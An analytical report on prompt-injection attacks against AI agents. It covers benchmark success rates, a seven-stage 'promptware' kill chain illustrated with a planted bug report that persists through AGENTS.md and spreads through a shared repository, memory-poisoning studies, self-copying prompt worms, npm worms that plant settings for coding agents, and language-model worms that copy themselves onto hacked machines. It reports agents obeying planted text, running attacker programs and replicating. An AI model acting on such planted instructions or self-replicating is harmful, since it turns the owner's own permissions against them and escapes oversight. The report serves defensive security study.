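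Developers now publish their own results in system cards, documents released with a new model that describe how they tested it. Anthropic gives the most detail. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that quotes the June card for Claude Fable 5, attackers who adapted their text to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that in July, attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's standing benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They did not succeed in any of 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 was browsing the web. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

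Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent encounters on the web, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Customers may also get answers from a model they didn't choose, because Fable 5.1's safeguards hand some requests to a fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that every successful break in the card's attack tests happened on that fallback.

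OpenAI's results are less detailed but support the same conclusion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack arrived directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how an outsider would normally reach somebody else's agent. An older comparison of Google's models, reported by SecurityWeek, used an automated attack that generates many candidate texts and repeatedly refines the promising ones. In an email scenario, it worked in 99.8% of trials on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Google has released two generations of Gemini since then, so the figures show progress against a determined attack but not how well current models resist it.

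Most of these tests count any harmful action, such as forwarding a private email, not just installing malware. There is more direct evidence that commercial agents can still run hostile code. In July, an individual tester got a current coding agent to run untrusted code in some of ten trials (veganmosfet, 2026, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*). Tenet Security claimed a much higher success rate, 85%, for its false error reports against real targets in June.

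Tenet's 85% is far higher than the system cards' rates of 2% or less, partly because Tenet counted targets while the system cards mostly count attempts or scenarios. The rest of the gap may come from the kind of instruction used in each test. A model can learn to treat a web page's instruction to email somebody's passwords to a stranger as suspicious, because it has nothing to do with the task. A repair command in an error report looks much less suspicious when the agent's task is to repair errors. If that explains the difference, low benchmark scores are good evidence that current models detect out-of-place instructions, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to install malware presented as a routine part of the job.

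### When the attacker can try again

A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker gets few tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once. That chance would be about 10% with ten attempts and 95% with 300. To keep the risk from 100 attempts down to 1%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

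The Italian counting rule made it easy for a model to be labeled "vulnerable". By the same arithmetic, a model with a 10% chance of running the malware on each attempt would have had an 85% chance of getting that label over 18 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Citing Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that an attack on the model as a computer-use agent, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have been almost certain to succeed within about 20. The likely reason for the difference is that some situations are easy to exploit, while in others the attack keeps failing however often the attacker tries. The formula therefore overstates the danger when a single average covers easy and hard cases together. Even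 so, the rise from 17.8% to 78.6% shows that the rate for one attempt can greatly understate the risk.

Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without those safeguards. A single success rate therefore means little, because a model can be very safe in one kind of work and easy to hijack in another. The coding result also doesn't show that the problem was solved in February. Fable 5, a later model, had a coding rate above zero in June, more likely because the test was harder than because the model was weaker.

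Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker can see why one failed and improve the next, as Google's automated attack did. Few real attackers can read the agent's whole conversation, as the competition's entrants could. An outsider who has planted text in a document may learn only whether the malware connected back, and each failure risks alerting the owner.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If agents at 100 companies read the same poisoned page and each has a 1% chance of being hijacked, the attacker can expect one success on average. The outcomes are likely to be correlated, however, because many of the agents run the same model and a text that hijacks one will often hijack the others. In the competition, successful texts also carried over between models. Texts that had beaten the most resistant models worked against others 44–81% of the time, while those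 that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who takes the time to break a strong model first may therefore end up with a text that works on many models.

The number of chances an outsider gets to hijack an agent depends less on the model than on what the agent's owner lets it read. An outsider may never get a chance to add text to a private folder, but can send any number of messages to a public bug tracker or an email inbox.

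## How does one planted instruction become a multi-stage intrusion?

Besides making an agent run one command, a planted instruction can make it save the instruction for later, fetch new orders from the attacker, or pass the instruction on to other systems. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues described this as a kill chain with seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. They call prompts built to behave like malware inside an application "promptware". Their definition excludes attacks that only exploit mistakes in ordinary software, so Plugin4Shell would not count.

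In this chain, the attacker hijacks someone else's agent and doesn't need one of their own. Most of the stages depend on a permission that the owner has given the agent.

Suppose a company publishes a free code library and lets anyone report bugs. Every morning, one of its programmers asks a coding agent to read the new reports and fix what it can. The agent runs from the programmer's account and can edit files, run commands, open web pages and upload code to the company's shared repository without asking for approval. One morning, someone reports a real crash and includes instructions meant for an agent in the steps for reproducing it.

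### Getting in and getting obeyed

*Initial access* begins when the attacker plants the text and ends when the text reaches the model's input. It roughly covers weaponization and delivery in the older Lockheed Martin chain. The agent only has to read something it has permission to read and outsiders can write, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or get a program past a filter. In the example, the attacker has access as soon as the agent opens the report. If the agent could read only reports that staff had checked, the attack would probably have ended at this stage.

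*Privilege escalation* normally means gaining rights that an account did not have, such as moving from ordinary user to administrator. Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which overcomes the model's refusals but leaves the account's rights the same. At this stage it matters whether the agent may act on its own judgement, because if it may, the attacker has to persuade only the model. In the example, the attacker may not need a jailbreak, since running the steps in a bug report is part of the agent's job. The attack would have ended here if the agent had needed approval to run commands and the programmer had noticed something wrong.

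### Looking around from the inside

Intruders traditionally carry out *reconnaissance* before they break in, as the Target thieves did. In promptware, the hijacked agent does it after the break-in. The planted text has the model check which files, tools and connected accounts it can reach, and then choose the next step. This helps an attacker who has poisoned a public page without knowing which applications will read it.

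The attacker in the example knows only that somebody's agent reads the bug reports, so the planted text has the agent look for login keys, instruction files and shared repositories. An agent allowed to read only a copy of the library's code would have found little of use.

An attacker who already knows the product can plan every step in advance and skip reconnaissance. Most seem to do this, since only one of the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues surveyed includes any reconnaissance.

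### Persistence

Promptware persists as text that the model will read again, whereas malware on an ordinary computer persists by arranging to start again after a restart. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence by how the text gets back into the model's input.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the attacker's text stays in a document, an email or a calendar entry, and takes effect whenever the application looks it up. One demonstration from August 2025 used a calendar invitation sent to a user of Google Assistant. When the user asked about their calendar, the assistant read the planted text, which made it wait for an everyday word such as "thanks" and then open a video call that showed the user to the attacker. This works even if the agent has no permission to write anything, as long as it keeps searching a place where the text remains.

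In retrieval-independent persistence, the application saves the text in its own long-term memory, which it loads into every conversation. This requires permission to write to that memory, or to an instruction file that is loaded in the same way. Brodt and colleagues say this guarantees that the text will come back, which retrieval-dependent persistence does not.

In the example, the bug report is still open the next morning, so the agent may read it again. The agent also follows an instruction in the planted text to add a line to the project's AGENTS.md. It loads that file every day, so it will keep reading the added line even after somebody deletes the report. If the agent had lacked permission to edit the file, the attacker would have had to rely on the agent rereading the report.

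The guarantee covers only loading the text, and the model may still ignore it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps separately by poisoning a single tool result and then giving an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna a series of ordinary tasks. Four of the five memory systems tested stored some form of the instruction almost every time, and the fifth did so 61% of the time. Yet the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. In one run, the Graphiti memory system stored the text word for word, but the facts it later retrieved did not include it.

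The same experiments show the difference between the two kinds of persistence. With Letta, a memory system that always gives the model a core set of notes, the attack still worked in about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions, while its success rate fell with the other four systems. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack worked in 1.5–5.3% of later tasks with the other systems but never with Letta, probably because the poisoned text failed to get into Letta's core notes. A well-used memory is therefore harder to poison than an empty one, at least with a single planted text.

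Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can get text into an agent's memory. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid a rule in material that a user gave to an agent with an unrelated question. For example, a rule might have the agent add an outsider to every new calendar event. Claude Code saved the rule in 67% of trials and OpenClaw in 74%. In later sessions that tested a saved rule, Claude Code followed it 82% of the time and OpenClaw 56%. By contrast, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, report that outside content rarely got Claude Code or Codex to overwrite its own memory files.

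The two results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues ran both agents on DeepSeek and Qwen models, while Gadgil and colleagues used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gadgil and colleagues also base their "rarely" on informal early attempts, for which they give no success rate. In their main experiment, the malicious text was already in the files at the start, and it often worked. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed a rule to write code that exposed the owner's private login key, but in nine of ten trials it installed an outdated package with known security flaws.

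Even a model that recognises a planted rule may leave it in place. Opus 4.7 left the key-stealing rule in the file in all ten of its longer trials, so a weaker model could later have obeyed it. GPT-5.2 took the instruction to install the flawed package and moved it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the folder. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the key-stealing rule worked in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions. The rate apparently rose because the agent found the key-stealing code in its own earlier work and took it for the project's normal practice.

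Attackers can also target the agent's settings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a flaw that let a malicious repository add settings that ran commands when the agent started, before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. Such changes affect everything the agent does afterwards and can remain after the user removes the add-on that made them.

All these results come from laboratories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviewed the research on poisoned memory and delayed attacks, found no destructive outbreak of this kind in real use.

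### Command and control

Ordinary malware provides *command and control* by running in the background and contacting the attacker's server for new orders. A language model runs only when somebody starts a conversation or a task, and anything an attacker inserts into one conversation is normally gone in the next. Something therefore has to make the model fetch new orders each time, which is why Brodt and colleagues say command and control requires persistence. The application must also have permission to fetch content from the internet.

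The first example in their survey is from October 2024. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how its author, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, turned ChatGPT into what he calls a "ZombAI". The victim had to use ChatGPT once to open a GitHub issue that Rehberger had written. Its text led ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory, and from then on ChatGPT opened another GitHub issue at the start of each new conversation and followed the instructions there. ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already visited, so Rehberger numbered his issues and had it save which came next.

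One of Rehberger's instructions changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and another had ChatGPT draw a picture based on what it remembered about the user. OpenAI had restricted which websites ChatGPT could open on its own, but it allowed GitHub. To steal data, Rehberger needed an allowed site where he could see what ChatGPT sent, and he found more than one. He reported the problems to OpenAI that month and recommended that ChatGPT ask users before saving a memory.

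Rehberger remotely controlled ChatGPT but not the victim's computer. He could use only the tools that ChatGPT had, and none of his code ran on the computer. Slides from a 2023 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, had already described language models that fetch instructions from an attacker's server and carry an infection in their memory. Later attacks used ChatGPT's memory in other ways. OpenAI patched one, called ZombieAgent, in mid-December 2025, three months after learning of it, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

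The only other example in the survey is Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot from January 2026. Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server, but the foothold lasted only one session. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as surviving across sessions, so either Reprompt did not persist or command and control requires less persistence than they say.

In the bug-report example, the new line in AGENTS.md has the agent check a public web page each morning for "project notes", and the attacker can rewrite that page at any time. An agent without permission to open outside web pages could not have fetched the notes. The attacker could still have sent new instructions by filing more bug reports, which the agent reads anyway. But each report would have to fool the model again, whereas the agent treats a line in AGENTS.md as an instruction from its owner.

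### Spreading, and the attacker's goal

*Lateral movement* traditionally depends on stolen passwords or flaws in other machines on the network. Promptware can instead use connections the owner set up on purpose. On the same device, a hijacked assistant can start other applications, as Google Assistant did when it opened the video call. Promptware can also reach other people's systems through shared documents, messages and code, and some prompts instruct the agent to copy them into whatever it sends. For this, the agent needs permission to open other applications or to write where other people's agents will read.

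In the example, the agent uploads the altered AGENTS.md to the shared repository along with its fix for the crash. The programmer's colleagues download the latest version, and their agents load the attacker's line too. This would not have happened if the agent had needed a colleague's review to upload changes and that colleague had read the whole change.

*Actions on objective* are whatever the attacker wanted to achieve, as in the older chain, but here the application's tools limit what the attacker can do. An email assistant can leak or send email, and an assistant connected to a house can open the windows. In the survey, the most common outcome was data theft. Brodt and colleagues consider remote code execution, in which the attacker's own code runs on the victim's machine, the most severe. In the example, the agent downloads and starts a program from the attacker, which requires permission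 to run programs from outside the project.

### When ordinary malware takes over

Once the attacker's program is running, it does not need the agent. Brodt and colleagues point out that remote code execution may begin a new kill chain, separate from the promptware one.

Rehberger also demonstrated this handover in October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released an early version of Claude that could operate a computer. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes a web page that asked Claude to download and start a "support tool", which was really a conventional remote-control program. Claude had objected to some of Rehberger's earlier attempts, but this time it downloaded the program, searched for the file when it could not find it, made it executable, and started it. The program then connected to Rehberger's server and let him type commands on the machine himself. Anthropic had warned about such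 attacks in its documentation.

Ten months later, the same attack worked on the coding agent OpenHands, as Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann*. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* adds that the planted text could also be in a GitHub issue, which would closely resemble the invented bug report.

In that example, the second chain starts at about the installation stage of the Lockheed Martin model. The program sets itself to start whenever the programmer logs in, and contacts the attacker's server. It can copy the programmer's login keys, which the attacker can use to enter the company's other machines. The program will keep running even if the programmer then closes the agent, cleans up AGENTS.md and deletes the bug report. A person or the attacker's own agent can send it commands without having to manipulate the victim's model any further.

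*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes the same handover in agents that test other systems' security, where a hostile target can take over the tester's machine.

The handover also explains why the survey contains only two cases of command and control through prompts. An attacker who can run a program has little reason to steer a language model through web pages, because conventional tools are faster and execute commands exactly. Controlling a model through prompts is mainly useful against assistants like ChatGPT that can't run programs on the user's machine. An attacker might still want both, because if the company removed the program but overlooked the line in AGENTS.md, the agent could reinstall the program the next morning.

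Most promptware stages are optional, so the older chain's principle that breaking any one step stops the attack does not fully apply. In the example, an agent that could not edit AGENTS.md, open outside web pages chosen by the attacker or upload code might still have run a program that the planted text presented to it on the first morning. Of the permissions mentioned so far, this attacker needed only those for reading unchecked reports and for running unapproved commands or outside programs.

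### What the survey of 36 attacks shows

Brodt and colleagues applied their model to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked which stages each attack included. The table gives their results.

| Period | Attacks | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
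| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

The paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages and its introduction reports at least 15, but a recount of the detailed list gives 22. The introduction's figure matches the number of such attacks from 2025 and January 2026 alone. No attack included more than five stages.

The paper describes a steady increase, but most of it came between 2023 and 2024, and its list includes only three attacks from 2023. The share with four or more stages then went from 7 of 12 to 15 of 21, a change too small to mean much with so few attacks. The first attack with five stages dates from March 2024, and no later attack has had more. Part of the early growth must also come from changes in the applications, since an attack cannot persist in an assistant's memory until the assistant has one.

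Most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations. Rehberger is responsible for 12 of the 36, and Ben Nassi, one of the survey's authors, helped write three of the nine with five stages. One exception is the November 2024 attack on Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, in which somebody got the agent to pay out $47,000. The survey is therefore good evidence that attacks of four or five stages are possible against products people use, but it provides little evidence of how often criminals attempt them.

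The number of stages is also a poor guide to how much damage an attack does. Five entries list remote code execution as their outcome, and none has more than four stages. Rehberger's attack on Claude gave him control of the whole machine in three stages, one fewer than an attack that leaked private messages from the workplace chat service Slack. His attack counts as only three because an ordinary program provided the persistence and remote control.

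### Does the model stretch its terms?

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, objects that writers on the subject use "privilege escalation" both for getting a model to drop its refusals and for getting an agent to misuse permissions it already has. The second requires no jailbreak and is the confused deputy problem. McHugh, who works for the AI security company Preamble and proposes a competing scheme, would record the two separately. He classes EchoLeak, a theft of data through Microsoft's Copilot, mainly as misuse of existing access.

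The distinction matters for malware because better refusal training may do little to stop an agent from misusing permissions it already has. It also affects the survey's figures. Brodt and colleagues found privilege escalation in 33 of the 36 attacks, under labels ranging from role-playing to tools that ran automatically. If that stage did not count, only nine attacks would still have four stages.

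Retrieval-dependent persistence raises a similar problem, because an email that hijacks an assistant and then stays in the inbox counts as both initial access and persistence, even though the attacker did nothing extra. Without the nine cases of this kind, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

Brodt and colleagues anticipate such complaints. They concede that the model has no real equivalent of user accounts or administrator rights, that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp, and that attackers may skip or merge stages. They offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". There are many alternatives. Damianakis and Psounis count more than a dozen ways of classifying these attacks, organised along incompatible lines.

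That is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, because the chain draws attention to what an agent could do after reading a planted instruction, and the term "prompt injection" does not. It is a weaker defence of the survey's main result, because a count of stages can't be more precise than the boundaries between them.

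## Can an attack spread from agent to agent without the attacker?

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing each step. Some attacks involving AI can already do this, but people use "AI worm" for three different things. The first is a prompt that makes each agent that reads it pass it on. The second is a worm written as ordinary code that also plants instructions or settings for any coding agents it finds. The third is a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new machine. Only the second kind has spread widely outside laboratories. The other two have worked in researchers' experiments, and there is one report of a self-copying prompt in a little-used public code repository.

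A self-copying prompt hijacks the victims' own agents, whereas a worm that runs a model is itself the attacker's agent. The worm runs on hacked machines and doesn't need its victims to have agents.

### When an outbreak grows

Suppose an infected agent's output reaches *n* other agents, and each obeys the attacker's text with probability *p*. One infection then causes, on average,

R = *n* × *p*

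new infections. If the output reaches 20 others and each obeys with probability 0.1, R is 2. One infection causes two more, those cause four, and the tenth generation has about 1,000. At a probability of 0.04, R is 0.8 and the attack dies out, after about five infections in total on average. The dividing line is an R of 1, which with 20 contacts means a probability of 0.05. A defender can therefore stop an outbreak without making agents immune, but the more agents each one can reach, the lower the probability has to be. With 1,000 contacts, it has to be below one in 1,000.

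This simple model ignores luck. Even at an R of 2, the attack has about an 18% chance of dying out early because the first few infections happen to cause no others. The model also assumes an endless supply of uninfected agents, whereas a real outbreak slows as it runs out of them. It gives every agent the same number of contacts, but one popular software package can reach millions of machines while most packages reach hardly any. It treats each agent's response as independent, although the same text tends to work on agents that run the same model. Finally, R changes over time, because an infected agent may keep trying the same targets until it succeeds or its owner cleans up the machine.

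### Prompts that copy themselves

The best-known self-copying prompt is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and named after the first internet worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve related messages when drafting a new one. The attacker sends a single email containing a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the assistant's output, and a harmful instruction, in this case to add private details from the user's other emails. If the assistant retrieves that email while drafting, the draft contains the attacker's text, and the next recipient's assistant stores it in turn. The user doesn't have to click on anything, but, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the application must store, retrieve and process the email automatically.

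Cohen and colleagues wrote their own assistant because they did not want to release a worm into a commercial one. They gave it 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails to help it write a reply or expand a draft, about 20% of its output contained both the worm and private data. They conclude that an infected assistant would infect a new one with every five emails.

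That rate depends on conditions that favored the worm. Each mailbox held only 101 emails, so the assistant retrieved about a fifth of them each time. In a mailbox of thousands, the worm's email would compete with far more messages for retrieval. The email also began with the opening of Wikipedia's article on Enron, which made it resemble the company's mail. In a separate test where the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm's email 77% of the time with that opening but about 20% of the time with a generic greeting. A user who read a draft before sending it would also see the copied instructions and a list of private details.

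Getting the worm to copy itself was less of a problem. The researchers passed it along chains of 20 assistants, assuming that each one retrieved it. Up to the eleventh assistant, more than 90% of outputs contained both an exact copy of the worm and stolen data. By the twentieth, the figure was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the assistant's context. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, a newer open model, and found that it still worked.

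Morris II spreads without the attacker, but this limits its use. The worm can't control where an email goes, so the stolen details reach whomever the victim is writing to, and nothing comes back to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that it would be used to embarrass people or to spread spam and propaganda.

In one experiment in *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) had a chain of agents handle a user's request. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the attacker's text, and the others planned, summarised and edited the answer. When each agent could see only part of the earlier messages, an instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one could get through the whole chain. All the agents belonged to one application, though, so the infection gave the attacker deeper access to one victim's system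 but did not reach new victims.

GPT-3.5, the older model in the test, resisted infection better than GPT-4o, but mostly because it made mistakes when it tried to follow the attack's instructions. When GPT-4o failed to spread the text, it had usually ignored the attack. A self-copying prompt spreads only if the model copies it accurately, so a more capable model can be better at spreading it once it follows the instructions.

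Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached all 10 agents in a small town within about five turns and all 50 in a larger town within about eleven. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained. Each agent recalled only its three highest-scoring memories, and a model rated each memory's importance. The attacker's text asked for the highest rating, which raised its average from 1.9 to 10 out of 10 with GPT-4o. Without that request, agents stopped recalling the text and the infection died out after three turns.

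Rehberger, who had earlier turned ChatGPT into a "ZombAI", designed AgentHopper to move between different people's computers. He wrote it in August 2025 after finding flaws in several coding agents that let planted text run a program. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a single text with separate instructions for GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. Whichever of these agents reads the text downloads and starts a program, which inserts the text into the programmer's other code repositories and uploads them. When a colleague downloads one of those repositories and opens it with an agent, the process repeats. Ordinary code copies the text, so the model has to follow the planted instructions only once on each machine, and the text doesn't degrade from one copy to the next.

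Rehberger built a switch into AgentHopper that asked for his approval before it altered any repository. The vendors have fixed all the flaws he used, but the underlying problem remains, according to heise online's *39C3*, a report on a later talk he gave. Brodt and colleagues count AgentHopper as one of the three worms in their survey of 36 attacks. Two of the three reached five stages, a higher share than in any other category, which makes sense because a worm needs both persistence and a way to spread.

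Later research has also been limited to the laboratory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports work in controlled environments. thenote.app's *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) summarises an August preprint from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL. In the preprint's simulation, text spread among coding agents through the files they use to carry notes from one session to the next.

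The exception is a blog post by Mycel Network, *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus*, about a public repository advertised as a way for coding agents to coordinate. According to the post, hidden instructions in the repository make agents copy those instructions into all the code they write. Ten users had bookmarked the repository and one other account had a copy, so even if the post is right, there is no sign that the instructions spread far.

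### Ordinary worms that plant instructions for agents

In February 2026 the security company Socket reported a worm called SANDWORM_MODE in 19 JavaScript packages on npm. The packages had names resembling those of popular ones, including claude-code (Raj, *SANDWORM_MODE*, 2026). According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), the worm stole cryptocurrency keys as soon as it ran. On a programmer's computer, it waited two to four days before doing anything more conspicuous. It then spread using whatever credentials it had found. With an npm publishing token, it added itself to every package the victim could publish, and with GitHub tokens or login keys, it added itself to the victim's repositories.

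SANDWORM_MODE also attacked the victim's AI assistants. It installed a false tool server, a program that offers tools to assistants, and registered it as trusted in the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and two other products. Text from the server contained instructions for the assistants to collect login keys, cloud credentials and tokens without telling the user. The worm used this technique, called prompt injection, for theft and did not need it to spread. SecurityWeek reports that the worm also used a language model on the victim's machine to disguise its code, for example by renaming variables. The model did not choose where the worm spread.

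CrowdStrike describes a routine in the worm that destroys the user's files if the worm can neither spread nor send out stolen data, but SecurityWeek says the routine was switched off. npm and GitHub removed the packages after the disclosure, according to Field Effect.

CrowdStrike examined 14 of the worm's behaviours and found some trace of nine, but only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. Coding agents and automated build systems also routinely run commands, rewrite settings and publish packages, so a worm doing the same is hard to pick out.

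The worm that began in the npm package keyv on 4 August 2026 spread much further. Researchers call it ChainDrop and place it in a family of npm worms known as Shai-Hulud. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes how stolen publishing credentials keep it going:

1. A programmer or an automated build system installs a poisoned package. npm can let a package run a script before installation, and the script starts the malware.
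2. The malware searches the machine for credentials, including npm publishing tokens. It can use only tokens that allow publishing without a second login step.
3. It lists every package that the token's owner may publish, downloads the latest version of each, adds itself, raises the version number and publishes the result.
4. Other machines install the new version as a routine update, and some of them hold publishing tokens too.

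According to the timeline in Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), the first malicious change to keyv's code came at 09:02 UTC, from its maintainer's hijacked GitHub account. Six minutes later, a comment from the same account warned people not to publish anything, but a poisoned version of keyv appeared on npm at 09:35. By 10:28, ten more of the maintainer's packages had followed. Cycode's *No install required* attributes hundreds of further releases within hours to the worm itself.

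Counts of the affected packages vary. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that the firm SafeDep verified 353 poisoned versions of 79 packages, and that another firm, Aikido, counted 1,381 versions of at least 868 packages. Aguirre's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (2026) also gives 1,381 versions, but only 434 packages. Since 868 is exactly twice 434, somebody may have counted each package twice. Elastic's figure of "over 400" fits the lower number.

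Aguirre adds that people install these packages more than two billion times a month. That figure covers all versions over a whole month, so it isn't a count of infections, and a machine that installed a poisoned version helped the worm spread only if it held usable credentials. In the growth model, *n* is enormous and *p* is tiny. Suppose a poisoned release reaches 100,000 machines and one in 20,000 holds a suitable token. Each release would then yield five new tokens, enough for rapid growth. Most stolen tokens would give access to packages that hardly anyone uses, so an outbreak like this depends heavily on a few very popular packages.

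With the right GitHub credentials, ChainDrop also wrote settings files into up to 50 branches (parallel versions) of each repository it could reach. These files start the malware when somebody opens the repository in Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, or starts a Claude Code session in it. The software around the model runs the command regardless of how the model would respond to it, so the attack needs no prompt injection, and training models to resist planted text would not help. The worm spread mainly through npm tokens, and coding agents were only an additional route, although Cycode's subtitle says that it "weaponized AI coding agents".

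The same technique appeared before and after August. Hive Security (2026) describes a wave on 19 May that poisoned 323 npm packages and used the same kind of start-up settings. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports another ChainDrop case in October with the same settings files.

ChainDrop did not need anyone to direct its spread, but the attacker could still give an infected machine new orders at any time. ChainDrop looked up the address of the attacker's current server on a public blockchain, sent the stolen credentials there, and ran any code that the server returned.

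### Worms that run their own model

The mid-2026 reports of an autonomous AI worm come from research by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine and to try another if the first fails. Conventional worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they rely on stops them.

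The attacker starts the worm on one machine and does nothing more. The worm looks for other machines on the network, studies one, breaks in, tries to gain administrator rights, and starts a copy of itself there. It uses an openly available AI model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). If the new machine has a suitable GPU, the worm installs a copy of the model there too. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to a machine that has the model. No AI company can shut the worm down by closing an account, and the attacker doesn't pay for the computing. To make up for the small model's weaknesses, the surrounding software divides each attack into eight phases, supplies notes on relevant techniques, and shares stolen passwords among the copies. The researchers withheld the details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

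The researchers tested the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices. On average, it gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.) The longest chains of infection ran to seven generations. Because the worm could look up published advisories, it also broke into machines through flaws that became public after the model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts.

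A single attempt to break into a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the AI model chose a sensible attack but made a mistake in the code. Other copies tried again later, often successfully. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady pace and then levelled off as only the difficult ones remained, so the outbreak did not closely follow the doubling in the simple model.

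The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none of the machines had antivirus software or an active firewall. In a typical company, the worm would have to find the weak machines among many secure ones while security staff looked for it. The researchers had deliberately given it no way to hide.

The main runs also left out part of the design, because all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. The researchers tested separately whether the worm could install its model on a new machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiments therefore show that each part works, but no outbreak ran entirely on stolen processors, so the abstract's statement that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical" goes slightly too far.

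Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether an agent could both break into a machine and copy a model onto it. The agent had to exploit a flaw in a web application, steal credentials, and set up a working copy of a model and its surrounding software on the compromised machine. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and successful copies could attack other machines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4. The Claude models installed copies of Qwen rather than of themselves, so an outbreak that began with Opus 4.6 would continue at Qwen's success rate. At 33% per target, each copy would have to attack more than three vulnerable machines on average for the outbreak to grow.

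## What have attackers done so far with their victims' own agents?

Between July 2025 and October 2026, attackers used their victims' coding agents, or tampered copies of them, in at least five well-documented incidents. In most of these, ordinary malware and stolen credentials did nearly all the damage, and would have done it even if the victims had had no agents. The agent may have been essential in two cases, but the public record for both is unclear about how the attacker got in.

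### Amazon Q, July 2025

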